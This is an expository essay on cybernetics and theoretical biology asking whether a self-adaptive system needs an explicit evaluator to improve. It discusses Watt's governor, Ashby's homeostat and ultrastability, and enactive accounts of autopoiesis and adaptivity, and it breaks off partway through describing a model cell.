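# Whether a self-adaptive system needs an explicit evaluator to improve

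## What counts as an evaluator, and what counts as improving?

A **self-adaptive system** changes its own parameters, not only its momentary state, in response to what happens to it. Brains, immune systems and computer programs that learn are all self-adaptive in this sense. Some of these systems contain a part that rates how well they are doing, and the rest of the system uses the rating to adjust. Others change until they work, although no part of them computes a score. A famous early example of the second kind is the homeostat, a device of four linked electromagnetic units that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. It altered its own settings until it was stable.

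Can a system without a part that rates it be directed at improvement, or only at staying within limits? Researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), theoretical biology, control engineering and AI have addressed this question, but they use the words "adaptation", "goal" and "improvement" differently, so these terms need to be defined first.

### States, parameters and attractors

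A marble released near the rim of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. Its state at any moment is its position and speed. An **attractor** is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system moves toward from nearby states and then stays in. Here, the attractor is the marble at rest at the bottom. The **basin of attraction** is the set of all starting states that lead to the attractor. For the bowl, this includes any position inside the rim, as long as the marble isn't moving fast enough to jump out. An egg box has a dozen attractors, each with its own basin, so where the marble ends up depends on where it starts.

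The shape of the bowl, the friction and the pull of gravity are parameters, which stay fixed while the marble rolls and determine how it rolls. Pressing a dent into the side of the bowl creates a new attractor, whose basin was previously part of the old attractor's basin. If the bowl were soft clay and the marble dented it while rolling, the two together would be a self-adaptive system, though a poor one.

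Much of the literature defines adaptation as keeping something the same. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby's ideas, counts behaviour as adaptive if it helps keep the organism's essential variables within viable limits. Essential variables are quantities closely tied to survival, such as body temperature. Lecture notes that draw on the same course, Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, define an adaptive system as one that responds to disturbances by altering itself or its environment to maintain some invariant, such as survival. A system can satisfy either definition indefinitely without getting better at anything, and it may even get worse as long as it stays within the limits.

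Improvement is harder to define. A new pair of leather shoes stretches where the foot presses and fits after some weeks, but over the same weeks the soles wear thin. Use changes the shoe's parameters in both cases, so both meet the definition of self-adaptive. Breaking in is an improvement and wearing out a deterioration only by some standard, such as comfort or dry feet. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) separates learning from wear and tear in much the same way, by whether performance improves on an objective function, a formula that scores it. Whether a system maintains or improves also depends partly on which quantity an observer chooses to record. For example, a regulator that holds a growth rate constant maintains that rate, while the thing that is growing gets larger.

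A system is **improvement-directed** if it tends, from many starting points and despite disturbances, to change so that its later versions do better by a stated standard. The conditions about starting points and disturbances exclude lucky accidents. They have a precedent in two marks of goal-directed behaviour that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed and that Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* discusses at length. Plasticity is reaching the same state from different beginnings or by different paths, and persistence is adjusting to whatever might prevent the system from reaching it. By the standard of fit, a leather shoe is improvement-directed for a few weeks, until it fits and stops improving.

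### Watt's governor

A factory steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. James Watt solved this problem with a device already used in windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so when the arms rise, the valve partly closes and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens to let in more steam.

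For a given engine speed ω, the angle θ of the arms from the vertical obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right are the outward swing, the weight of the balls pulling them back down, and the damping that stops the arms from swinging for ever. When the arms hang steadily at an angle, swing and weight cancel, which gives cos θ = g / (l n²ω²). A faster engine means a wider angle. The desired speed appears nowhere in the equation. It comes out of the arms, linkage, valve and load acting together, and only roughly, since under a heavier load the engine settles at a somewhat lower speed.

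The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made Watt's governor famous in cognitive science with *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), which compares it with an imaginary "computational governor". The computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the necessary change in pressure and the valve adjustment that would produce it, adjusts the valve and starts again. Either machine would keep the flywheel near the required speed, but only the computational governor contains a quantity that represents the difference between the actual and desired speeds.

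Van Gelder drew a stronger conclusion, that Watt's governor has no representations at all, not even of speed. Among his reasons were that the arm angle lags behind the engine speed except at equilibrium, and that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one standing in for the other. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, and that Watt inserted the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. On his analysis, a representation involves the thing represented (the flywheel's speed), a state that carries information about it (the arm angle), and a user of that state (the valve). The lag does not rule this out, because representations can be late or wrong. Nor does the continuous interaction, because a state can stand for something it constantly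 interacts with.

Bechtel has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it establishes only that the arms stand for the engine's speed, not for whether that speed is a good one. We can check this by changing the standard. If we adjust the linkage so that the engine settles at a new speed, the arms still hang at the same angle as before at any given speed. In the computational governor, by contrast, entering a new desired speed changes the discrepancy at once, before the flywheel's speed has changed. The valve is a harder case, because its opening at a given speed does depend on the linkage. Still, the valve is where the machine acts on the steam, and no other part of the governor uses its position as a report.

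Watt's governor therefore has a **built-in criterion**, a standard that a system's construction makes it meet, whether or not any part represents that standard. The governor is not self-adaptive, at least if we draw its boundary in the natural way. If we study the engine alone, the valve opening is a parameter that the governor alters. If we study the engine and governor as one system, the valve opening is a variable, and the parameters are things like arm length and gearing, which the machine never alters. Di Paolo notes a similar ambiguity in machines that reorganise themselves after a large shock. One observer sees a single complicated regulator and another sees a simple regulator that has learned, depending on the timescale and what each counts as a parameter.

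### The explicit evaluator

An **explicit evaluator** is a part of a system that meets three conditions:

1. Its state stands for how well the system is doing.
2. Other parts read that state, in the sense that what they do depends on it.
3. It could change while the other parts stay as they are.

The arms of Watt's governor satisfy the condition about being read, and perhaps the one about separate alteration, but their state represents the wrong thing. A household thermostat satisfies all three conditions. Its electrical contact closes when the room is colder than the setting and opens otherwise, which turns the boiler on or off. Anyone can turn the dial without touching the boiler. At 18 degrees the contact may be open or closed depending on the dial, so its position amounts to an evaluation of the temperature.

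A classical chess program does the same thing on a larger scale. It generates positions that could arise a few moves ahead, and a scoring routine gives each a number based on the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. A search procedure then picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. If a programmer replaces the scoring routine and leaves the search as it is, the program will play a different style of chess.

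An evaluator doesn't have to be right to count as one. Bechtel borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that has only ever produced false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks. Similarly, a thermostat above a radiator will register a warm room while people at the other end are cold, and that reading will still control the boiler.

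Evaluators differ in how much they report, and the differences matter enough to need names.

| Strength | What the part's state reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No separate part | Nothing | Watt's governor |
| Trigger | Only that the system is out of limits | Household thermostat |
| Graded signal | How good or bad the present condition is | The discrepancy in van Gelder's computational governor |
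| Judge of options | How good courses not yet taken would be | The scoring routine of a chess program |

Adding a threshold turns a graded signal into a trigger, but the graded signal cannot be recovered from the trigger. In a thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, a contact that only opens and closes is in the same position at 12 degrees as at 17. A trigger therefore cannot rank two failures or two successes, which is the main reason to doubt that a trigger alone could steer a system toward anything better than acceptable.

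Having an evaluator is also separate from being self-adaptive. A chess program with a fixed scoring routine evaluates a vast number of options but doesn't get better over time, while the leather shoe adapts itself without evaluating anything.

### Goals

Older discussions put the question in terms of goals. The blog post *Goal attaining systems* (2011) summarises three kinds of system that the zoologist David McFarland distinguished in his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. A goal-achieving system, such as a doorbell buzzer or a flower that opens in the sun, recognises, if only implicitly, when it has reached a goal state. A goal-seeking system, such as a marble coming to rest in a bowl, moves towards a goal state without recognising when it has reached it. A goal-directed system, such as a thermostat or a person planning, represents the goal state and uses feedback control to bring it about.

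The distinction between goal-seeking and goal-directed systems is close to the one between systems without and with an explicit evaluator, but it is coarser. It groups the thermostat, which has only a trigger, with a human planner who judges options. Watt's governor does not fit the distinction well, since it has feedback control but no representation of the desired speed. McFarland's categories also all concern reaching a state. Someone can get better at chess every year without approaching a state at which the improvement would be complete, so a theory of goals does not by itself provide a theory of improvement.

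It is also unclear whether the marble has a goal at all. It passes Nagel's tests, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns when knocked away, yet hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Bedau considers several extra conditions meant to exclude it, but pendulums with no goal can meet each one. If the system must have two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature qualifies. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. If the causal connections must be complicated and indirect, one can hang pendulums from pendulums, power the magnet from a distant waterfall and let the length of the rubber band vary with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

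Bedau concludes that a system's dynamics do not determine whether it is goal-directed. He thinks a marble settling in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If the same marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble's movements would serve a goal, even though it moved exactly as before. The argument relies on firm intuitions about pendulums, and readers may not share his account of value. He is still persuasive that a system's tendency to settle in a state does not make that state good.

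### Where the ranking is

A system that reliably improves must arguably contain something that compares, because "better" is a comparison. A climber who cannot tell up from down will reach the summit only by luck. Most changes a complicated system could make to itself would damage it, and it is hard to see how it would keep finding the few good ones if nothing in it told them apart from the rest.

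The ranking may instead exist only in an observer's description. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, points out in *Intentions*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, that a ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around the obstacles in its path, but the trying is only in the watcher's mind. A program that rebuilds its tower of blocks whenever someone knocks it down gives a stronger impression of trying because the obstacles it overcomes are more complicated. According to Routledge's *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between scientists and philosophers, McFarland went further and questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all. The philosopher Alan Montefiore held that such concepts are indispensable to explaining the meaningful use of language.

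*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a thought experiment that gives some support to each side. A robot shoots at whatever registers as blue, so an onlooker would think its goal is to rid the world of blue. If it is fitted with lenses that invert colours, it shoots at yellow things instead. Nothing in its program corrects the error, so the goal of minimising blue was only the onlooker's. But the essay also says that a robot with human-level intelligence would notice that it was failing, which an evaluator makes possible.

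Bedau objects to the observer's view because, if goals depended on human interest, there would have been none before humans existed, and creatures that nobody ever discovers would have none. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal. These objections are stronger against the view as an account of goals than as an account of improvement. Once someone has chosen fit as the standard for a shoe, whether it fits better than it did last month doesn't depend on who is looking.

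So a claim that a system has improved has no definite meaning without a stated standard, but the standard need not be inside the system. An engineer can judge Watt's governor by the speed at which a mill should run, although no part of the governor represents that speed. The dispute is over whether a system that keeps improving needs a distinct part that represents its standard, or whether its construction, or the process that produced it, can serve the same function.

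## How did Ashby's homeostat adapt, and could it get better by degrees?

Ashby built the homeostat to test a theory of learning. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later it settles where the fire warms it without burning it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of machine could change its behaviour like this, and why the change is usually for the better even though nobody adjusts the machine.

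Ashby did not think the single nerve cell could explain adaptation, because a cell cannot detect whether its signal is correct. That depends on what everything else is doing. Suppose an engine driver closes the throttle by bending an elbow. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens the throttle, so the same nerve signal is now wrong.

Ashby treated adaptation as a kind of stability. The kitten is adapted when it and the fire together form a system that keeps the essential variables, such as skin temperature, within their limits. Learning is then a change from an unstable arrangement to a stable one, and Ashby called the mechanism that produces it **ultrastability**. An ultrastable system has parameters that jump to new values only when a variable reaches a limit. If the new values also let a variable reach its limit, the parameters jump again. The jumps end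 at the first set of values that keeps the variables in range, because nothing then triggers another. Ashby compared this with natural selection, since unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, much as animals that die can no longer breed. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) he extended the idea of selection to machines in general.

### Four magnets and a relay

The homeostat has four identical units, each topped by a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a small trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on how far the magnet has turned. A vacuum tube converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the center. Each unit's current constantly acts on the other three magnets through coils, and on its own magnet through a fourth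 coil.

On its way to each coil the current passes through a switch that fixes its direction and a potentiometer, an adjustable resistance, that fixes how much of it gets through. These are the machine's parameters. Provided the liquid in the troughs is viscous enough, the angle xᵢ of each magnet from its centre approximately obeys

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄  (i = 1, 2, 3, 4)

where aᵢⱼ, a number between −1 and +1, is the direction and strength of the push that magnet j gives magnet i. For one magnet acting only on itself this reduces to dx/dt = ax. A negative a shrinks any deviation, and a positive a makes it grow. With four magnets the sixteen numbers decide the matter jointly. Some sets of numbers bring all the magnets back to the centre after a nudge, and others send them off at increasing speed. The mathematical test is whether the four eigenvalues of the table of numbers,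 which are the rates at which the magnets' joint patterns of movement grow, all have negative real parts.

Ashby could set these parameters by hand or leave them to uniselectors, rotary stepping switches like those in telephone exchanges. Each unit had one uniselector with 25 positions, and each position put different components into the circuit. He took the components' values from a published table of random numbers, so the positions were in no planned order. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of positions.

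A relay in each unit connects the magnet to the uniselector. When the magnet has turned about 45 degrees from the centre, its current becomes strong enough to close the relay, which powers the uniselector. A separate device interrupts the circuit at regular intervals, so the uniselector steps to a new position every two or three seconds while the relay stays closed. Once the magnet swings back, the relay opens and the uniselector stays where it is.

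The machine thus runs at two speeds. In a fast loop, the magnets move one another through fixed connections. In a slow loop, the connections change, but only when the fast loop has failed to keep a magnet in range. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which is about artificial memories that must cope with a changing world, treats the homeostat as a precedent because it has these two loops.

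### Reversed wires and a glass fibre

In the simplest test, Ashby ran one unit alone, with its current feeding back to its own magnet through the uniselector. He pushed the magnet aside and it came back. Then he reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet further out. The magnet ran past the limit, the uniselector stepped once, and the new position happened to suit the reversed wiring. When he reversed the connection again, that position no longer worked. The next three positions also failed, and the fourth worked.

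When several units were connected, the homeostat could correct a fault in one link by changing another. Ashby joined three magnets in a ring, so that the first acted on the second, the second on the third and the third on the first. He then reversed the second magnet's action on the third by hand. The uniselector could not change that link, but it controlled the first magnet's action on the second, and it stepped until it had reversed that action. The two reversals cancelled each other, so the three magnets were stable again.

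Ashby used an automatic pilot to explain how the homeostat differs from ordinary feedback. When an aircraft rolls to the right, the autopilot moves the ailerons (the hinged flaps on the wings) to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the autopilot makes every small roll larger until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would close the relays and change the connections, and the first suitable combination would bring the aircraft level. Ashby added that the homeostat was not well suited to the job, and his comparison assumes that the aircraft survives the trials.

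Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of until the machine was finished. In one, he tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could move only as a pair. Three units that had been stable became unstable, the uniselectors stepped, and the machine settled with new connections. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again. The new settings worked only while the fibre was there, although no part of the machine could detect it.

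The strength of Ashby's method is that the designer has to specify very little. To stabilise a linear system of a thousand variables directly, a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly. The designer of an ultrastable system specifies about six things, including that the parameters can jump and that they do so near the limits of the essential variables. Ashby thought this was how genes could equip an animal to learn, since there are far too few genes to specify a brain's connections one by one. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a paper on computing modelled on living things, notes that the homeostat could even adapt to a cut wire, because the stepping switch could substitute another circuit.

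### Is the relay an evaluator?

The relay registers whether its magnet has gone too far by being open or closed. The uniselector reads the relay by moving only while it is closed. An engineer could also fit a relay that closes at 30 degrees, changing nothing else, and the machine would discard more settings. The relay therefore meets all three conditions for an explicit evaluator, and it is a trigger because it reports only that a limit has been crossed. The homeostat has four triggers, one for each magnet, and no part that combines them.

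Some descriptions of the homeostat seem to contradict this. *Mortal Computation* points out that the parts that do the selecting don't understand what they are doing, and Di Paolo stresses that Ashby's account doesn't use purposes to explain behaviour. By contrast, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* entry allows that the essential values may be interpreted as a goal or ideal, and *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes ultrastable systems as reorganising to preserve "internal norms". These descriptions disagree less than they seem to, because a mechanism's state can stand for something and affect what happens without the mechanism understanding it, as when a smoke alarm gets people out of a building.

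A better objection is that 45 degrees is bad only because Ashby decided so, since passing it does the magnet no harm. That is correct, and it means that the relay evaluates the machine by Ashby's standard, not the machine's own. Ashby knew how easily the standard could be changed. He wrote that if the states that trigger the jumps surround a different region, the system will settle in that region instead. Altering the incoming signal has the same effect. An ultrastable device that seeks bright places will seek red ones if a red filter covers its sensor.

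Ashby demonstrated this freedom by training the machine himself. With three units running, he pushed the first magnet and watched the second. If the second moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which closed its relay. After two of these punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in two more tests. The machine came to meet Ashby's own standard, which had nothing to do with balance, and the relay only transmitted his judgment, one bit at a time.

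No part of the homeostat measures stability, although stability is a built-in criterion. The relay responds only to a magnet's angle. If a set of connections would bring the magnets back from a push, but only after a swing past 45 degrees, the relay closes and the machine discards the setting. An unstable setting, under which the slightest touch would make the magnets run away, can last as long as they sit exactly at the centre. The machine meets the criterion because unstable settings usually lead to large angles sooner or later.

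The trigger gives no guidance on what to try next. The current from each magnet varies smoothly with the magnet's deviation, so a designer could have used it to compare two settings and keep the one with the smaller swings. In the homeostat, however, the relay reduces the current to a yes-or-no signal before it reaches the uniselector. Ashby defined trial and error to include this lack of guidance, with each new trial "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different".

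### Failures that animals share and failures they do not

Ashby put his criticisms of the homeostat in a separate chapter. He was trying to copy the brain rather than build the best possible machine, so he counted it in his favour if the homeostat failed where animals fail.

One such failure comes from badly placed limits. An ultrastable system changes only when something crosses a limit, so if the limit does not correspond to the real danger, the system will not change even as it comes to harm. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also cites a medical report by Boyd and Nie on an otherwise healthy seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. At the age of one she fractured and dislocated an arm without complaining. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands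 and knees, and more than once her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. She seems to have been able to learn, but she lacked the signal that something needed to change.

The method fails against sudden dangers even when the limits are well placed, because a trigger changes the system only after a mistake, and the first mistake may be fatal. Ashby imagines a homeostat that controls a powerful spring, which releases only when the magnets reach one position and then drags them far from the centre. Nothing on the way to that position closes a relay, so the machine would do nothing to avoid it. Hunters exploit the same weakness in animals. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful for as long as it can, and people who poison vermin make sure that the first dose kills.

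The length of the pause between trials also matters. If the uniselector steps too soon, it may leave a good setting before the magnets have had time to come back, and if it waits too long, a bad setting can do serious damage. Ashby chose the homeostat's interval himself.

Other failures have no counterpart in animals, and these worried Ashby more. The homeostat does not improve gradually. In the single-unit test it failed completely on three trials and succeeded completely on the fourth, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Some of the animal experiments that Ashby had used to support his theory also show gradual improvement that the homeostat lacks. The neurologist Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them crosswise, which amounts to reversing a connection in the homeostat. The monkey's movements were very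 clumsy at first and improved until they were close to normal.

The machine also does not retain the settings it finds. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, and Ashby restores the first, it has to start its search again, with no tendency to succeed faster than before. A child, by contrast, does not forget two times two after learning two times three. Later engineers added a memory that biased the search toward settings that had worked before, and according to *Mortal Computation* this made the machine settle sooner. Such a memory requires a signal that distinguishes successes from failures, but the relay already provides one.

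The homeostat can adapt to two environments only by finding a single setting that suits both. Ashby occasionally reversed one of the connections while the machine was running. A setting that was stable under only one polarity failed at the next reversal. Eventually the uniselector reached a position that was stable under both, and after that his reversals had no effect on it. He compared this to the way a snake moves, which works in both undergrowth and water.

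### The waiting times

Settings that suit everything at once are rare, and the time needed to find one grows very quickly. If each new setting has a probability p of being stable, independently of the settings before it, the average number of trials is 1/p. Ashby supposes that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that a machine facing one environment needs a second on average to find such a setting. The chance of suiting N environments is then one in 10ᴺ, and the average time is

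t = (1/10) × 10ᴺ seconds.

Finding a setting that suits three environments would take a minute and forty seconds, but twenty environments would take about 3.2 billion centuries. The real homeostat would do worse, since the example assumes ten trials a second and an endless supply of settings. On the same odds, about four of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations would suit five environments, and most likely none would suit seven.

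Adding parts to a single machine creates a similar problem. Ashby asked whether a homeostat with a hundred units would still settle, and tried to estimate how often a set of randomly chosen connections is stable. For one variable the chance is a half, and for two it is a quarter. He could find no formula for larger systems, so he filled tables with random whole numbers between −9 and 9 and tested each table for stability. He admitted that the results proved little, but they suggested that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable. A brain that had to find one setting that stabilised all of its ten billion nerve cells would search for ever.

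Human infants reach adult competence in about twenty years, so some part of the account had to be wrong. Ashby found it by comparing three ways in which a large number of variables, N, might become stable, if each has a probability p of doing so in any one second. In the first, all of them must become stable in the same second. In the second, they settle one after another, each starting when the previous one has finished. In the third, they all search at the same time, and each stays stable once it becomes stable.

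| How the variables settle | Average wait | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Each independently | Of the order of 1/p | 2 seconds for a typical variable |

Ashby gives about eight minutes and half a second, respectively, for the last two cases. He seems to have multiplied by a half where his formulas divide by it. The estimate for independent variables also needs a small correction, because the last of a thousand variables to settle takes longer than a typical one. Half of those still searching settle each second, and ten halvings reduce a thousand to about one, so the whole set takes about eleven seconds on average. These corrections don't affect the argument, which rests on the difference between minutes and a number of centuries with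 292 digits.

Car number plates give another example. Someone who wants to see ten cars in a row whose plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 should expect to watch about ten billion cars. Someone who can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on needs about a hundred by the formula N/p (Ashby puts it at fifty). Crystals form in the second way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into position at once, but a single molecule can attach to a crystal that has already begun to form.

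### Many small homeostats

As a remedy, Ashby considered many small ultrastable systems side by side, each with a few variables and its own limits, instead of one system in which everything acts on everything else. Each small system still searches by trial and error and stops when it finds a stable setting.

Sea anemones seem to learn in separate pieces like this. In an experiment that Ashby quotes, G. Parker alternately placed scraps of meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of an anemone's mouth. The anemone accepted both for eight or ten trials, then took only the meat. When Parker switched to the other side, the tentacles there accepted the paper and had to learn to reject it in the same way.

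A collection of separate parts has three properties that the homeostat lacked. It has gradation, because the whole is half adapted when half of the parts have settled. It has conservation, because settled parts stay settled while the others go on searching. It also has what Ashby called progression, because the number of settled parts never falls. If each unsettled part has an even chance of settling each second, about 500 of a thousand parts will have settled after one second, 750 after two and 875 after three.

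No part of the collection contains that number. Each relay signals one bit about one part, so only an observer who counts can know the total. Yet the collection is improvement-directed when judged by how many parts are within their limits. It tends toward a higher count from almost any starting point, and if something upsets a part, that part begins to search again. This is evidence against the view that steady progress requires an overall score.

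The collection of parts is a weaker answer to the claim that progress requires evaluation. It has no score for the whole, but each part has its own trigger, without which it would never abandon a bad setting. Improvement also stops once every part is within its limits, because every relay is then open and the search ends, even if much better settings exist. A part that has barely settled adds as much to the count as one that is comfortably within its limits.

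### Settings that survive disturbance

Ashby had a further argument, which suggests that the homeostat can do a little better than find a setting that keeps the magnets in range once. In practice the system keeps receiving small knocks, and it loses some settings more easily than others. Suppose that under one setting a variable comes to rest close to its limit, and under another it rests in the middle of its range. A small push may carry the variable over the limit under the first setting, in which case the system loses that setting and searches for a new one. The same push would leave the second setting in place. Over time, the system therefore tends to lose settings under which variables rest near their limits or circle close to them, and to keep those under which variables stay within a small region near the middle.

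The appendix to *Design for a Brain* puts this into mathematics. Let k be the probability that one random disturbance leaves a setting in place. A setting with that probability lasts for 1/(1 − k) disturbances on average. If the search turns up settings of each kind with frequency φ(k), then in the long run the share of time that the system spends in them is proportional to

φ(k) / (1 − k).

A setting with an even chance of surviving each knock lasts for two knocks on average, and one with a 99 per cent chance lasts for a hundred. If the search finds both kinds equally often, the system will spend fifty times as long in the sturdier kind. Sturdiness varies by degree, but no part of the system measures it. The relay's output is still only "yes" or "no", but over many knocks it is "no" more often for fragile settings, and that difference in frequency has the same effect as a graded signal.

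The homeostat could not show this effect directly, because its magnets always come to rest at the centre, but it could show a related one. Ashby let one unit act on another through a uniselector and kept moving the first magnet by hand. Whenever the connection passed on a large push, the second magnet swung past its limit and the uniselector stepped to a new position. It stopped at the first position that passed on only a weak push. An observer would see the machine respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, much as animals do when they get used to a noise.

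That experiment also shows that the tendency has little to do with quality in any wider sense. The sturdiest connection would have been one that passed on nothing, so that the second unit ignored the first. Ignoring a noise may be right for an animal if the noise is harmless, but it would be disastrous if the source were a predator that has missed so far. Repeated knocks select for whatever survives those particular knocks. They also work slowly, since each fragile setting is discarded only when a variable crosses its limit again. Ashby therefore placed an animal's triggers well inside the limits compatible with life.

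### Parts that undo each other

All of the progress described so far depends on the assumption that a change in one part does not affect the others. Completely separating the parts guarantees this but rules out most of what brains do. Ashby admits that wholly independent parts adapt quickly but cannot represent a complex organism, and that a richly connected system, which can, takes almost unlimited time to adapt.

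Even a little interaction can spoil parts that work well alone. Take two magnets, each with enough self-correction to return to the centre by itself, and let each push the other in its own direction:

dx/dt = −½x + y

dy/dt = −½y + x

If both units start at the same small angle, the push from the neighbour is twice as strong as the self-correction, so both angles grow until the relays close. Testing the parts in pairs is not enough either. Ashby gives an example of three variables that are stable alone and in every pair, but unstable when all three are joined.

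When parts interact, the number of settled parts can fall. A part that is still searching can push a settled neighbour past its limit, which makes the neighbour's uniselector step and lose a good setting. Conservation then fails, and progression fails as a result. Similarly, a learner driver who can only just keep the car in the middle of the road veers toward the pavement whenever he tries to change gear. Once he is skilled, changing gear no longer affects his steering, though he can still combine the two when a corner requires it.

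Ashby concluded that adaptation needs independence between parts as much as coordination, and that this independence could be partial and temporary. He proposed to achieve it with variables that respond to their surroundings only some of the time and otherwise stay constant. A constant variable passes on no changes, so it separates the parts on either side of it until it becomes active again. He kept working on this after the book appeared, and a 1956 entry in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* records that the separation of learning parts had "proved necessary", with a better proof than the book had offered. *A few “gems” from #WR_Ashby on the “accumulation of adaptations”* reproduces a later passage in which he told physiologists that they were quite wrong to suppose that enough cross-connections would make everything work well.

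Gradual adaptation also depends on the environment, because organism and environment form one system and a connection can run through either. Ashby's *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter from a later edition of the book reissued in 2008, therefore distinguishes environments whose parts affect one another strongly from those whose parts affect one another only a little. If a change in any part of the environment disturbs all the others, separating the parts inside the animal will not protect what it has learned. Separate triggers can produce progress where problems have parts that can be solved, and kept solved, one at a time.

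## If survival is all or nothing, where do better and worse come from?

The relay in Ashby's homeostat closes at 45 degrees because Ashby chose that angle, but nobody chose the limits of a bacterium. A bacterium that runs out of food stops repairing itself and falls apart. Some biologists and philosophers have therefore looked to living things for a standard that belongs to the system itself.

Their starting point is **autopoiesis**, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. It means a network of processes that keeps producing itself, including the boundary between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, gives a minimal example with three reactions:

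A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. One turn of the cycle makes two molecules of A out of one and adds a piece of membrane. The membrane pieces join into a bag that keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. Each part depends on the others working at a suitable rate. If B yields too little M, the membrane decays faster than the cell replaces it. If the membrane lets food in too slowly, the cycle runs down, and if it lets food in too fast, the cell bursts.

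In a 2002 paper, Andreas Weber and Varela argued that a system of this kind already has a standpoint from which things are good or bad. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had pointed out that an organism, unlike a rock, has to keep working to go on existing. On this view, sugar has no value in itself but is good for a bacterium that needs it to survive. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces a line of research to that paper. Enactive theory explains mind through the activity by which organisms maintain themselves, and after 2002 its followers increasingly described that activity in terms of value.

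### Alive at the edge of a cliff

Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that autopoiesis cannot account for degrees of good and bad. A network either goes on producing itself or it doesn't. A woman at the edge of a cliff is producing herself just as fully as a woman standing ten metres back, so by this standard they are equally well off and neither has a reason to move. Likewise, a bacterium in a sugar solution just strong enough to keep it alive is already producing itself. Autopoiesis explains why running out of sugar would be bad for the bacterium, but not why it swims toward more.

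Di Paolo's remedy was a further property, **adaptivity**. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When it is close enough to the boundary of viability, it does two things:

1. It distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the boundary from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on the difference.
2. It turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into the safe kind, or at least moves them in that direction, so that it does not reach the boundary while still heading outward.

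Two patients may both have a temperature of 34°C, but if one is cooling and the other is warming up, only the first is heading for trouble. Adaptivity means responding to that difference. The homeostat lacks it because its relay stays closed while the magnet is past 45 degrees, whether the magnet is swinging outward or back. Moving the limit inward, as Ashby recommended, gives an earlier warning but still no information about direction.

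The definition seems to require an evaluator, since something has to distinguish the tendencies. Di Paolo left open whether adaptivity comes from dedicated mechanisms or emerges from the system as a whole. As Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, the definition also gives no measure of how close to the boundary is close enough, or of how fast a tendency is. They also noticed that existing models came in two kinds. In some, the modeller imposed the limits and studied how a creature kept within them. In others, the limits arose from a model metabolism, but the metabolism had no behaviour. They built a model that combines behaviour with limits that arise from a metabolism.

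### A cell with a threshold

The model reduces a metabolism to two quantities. A is the concentration of all the substances that take part in the cell's self-production, and F is the concentration of food. Two molecules of A and one of F combine to make three of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. The amount of A therefore changes at the rate

dA/dt = −kb A³/6 + kf F A²/2 − kd A

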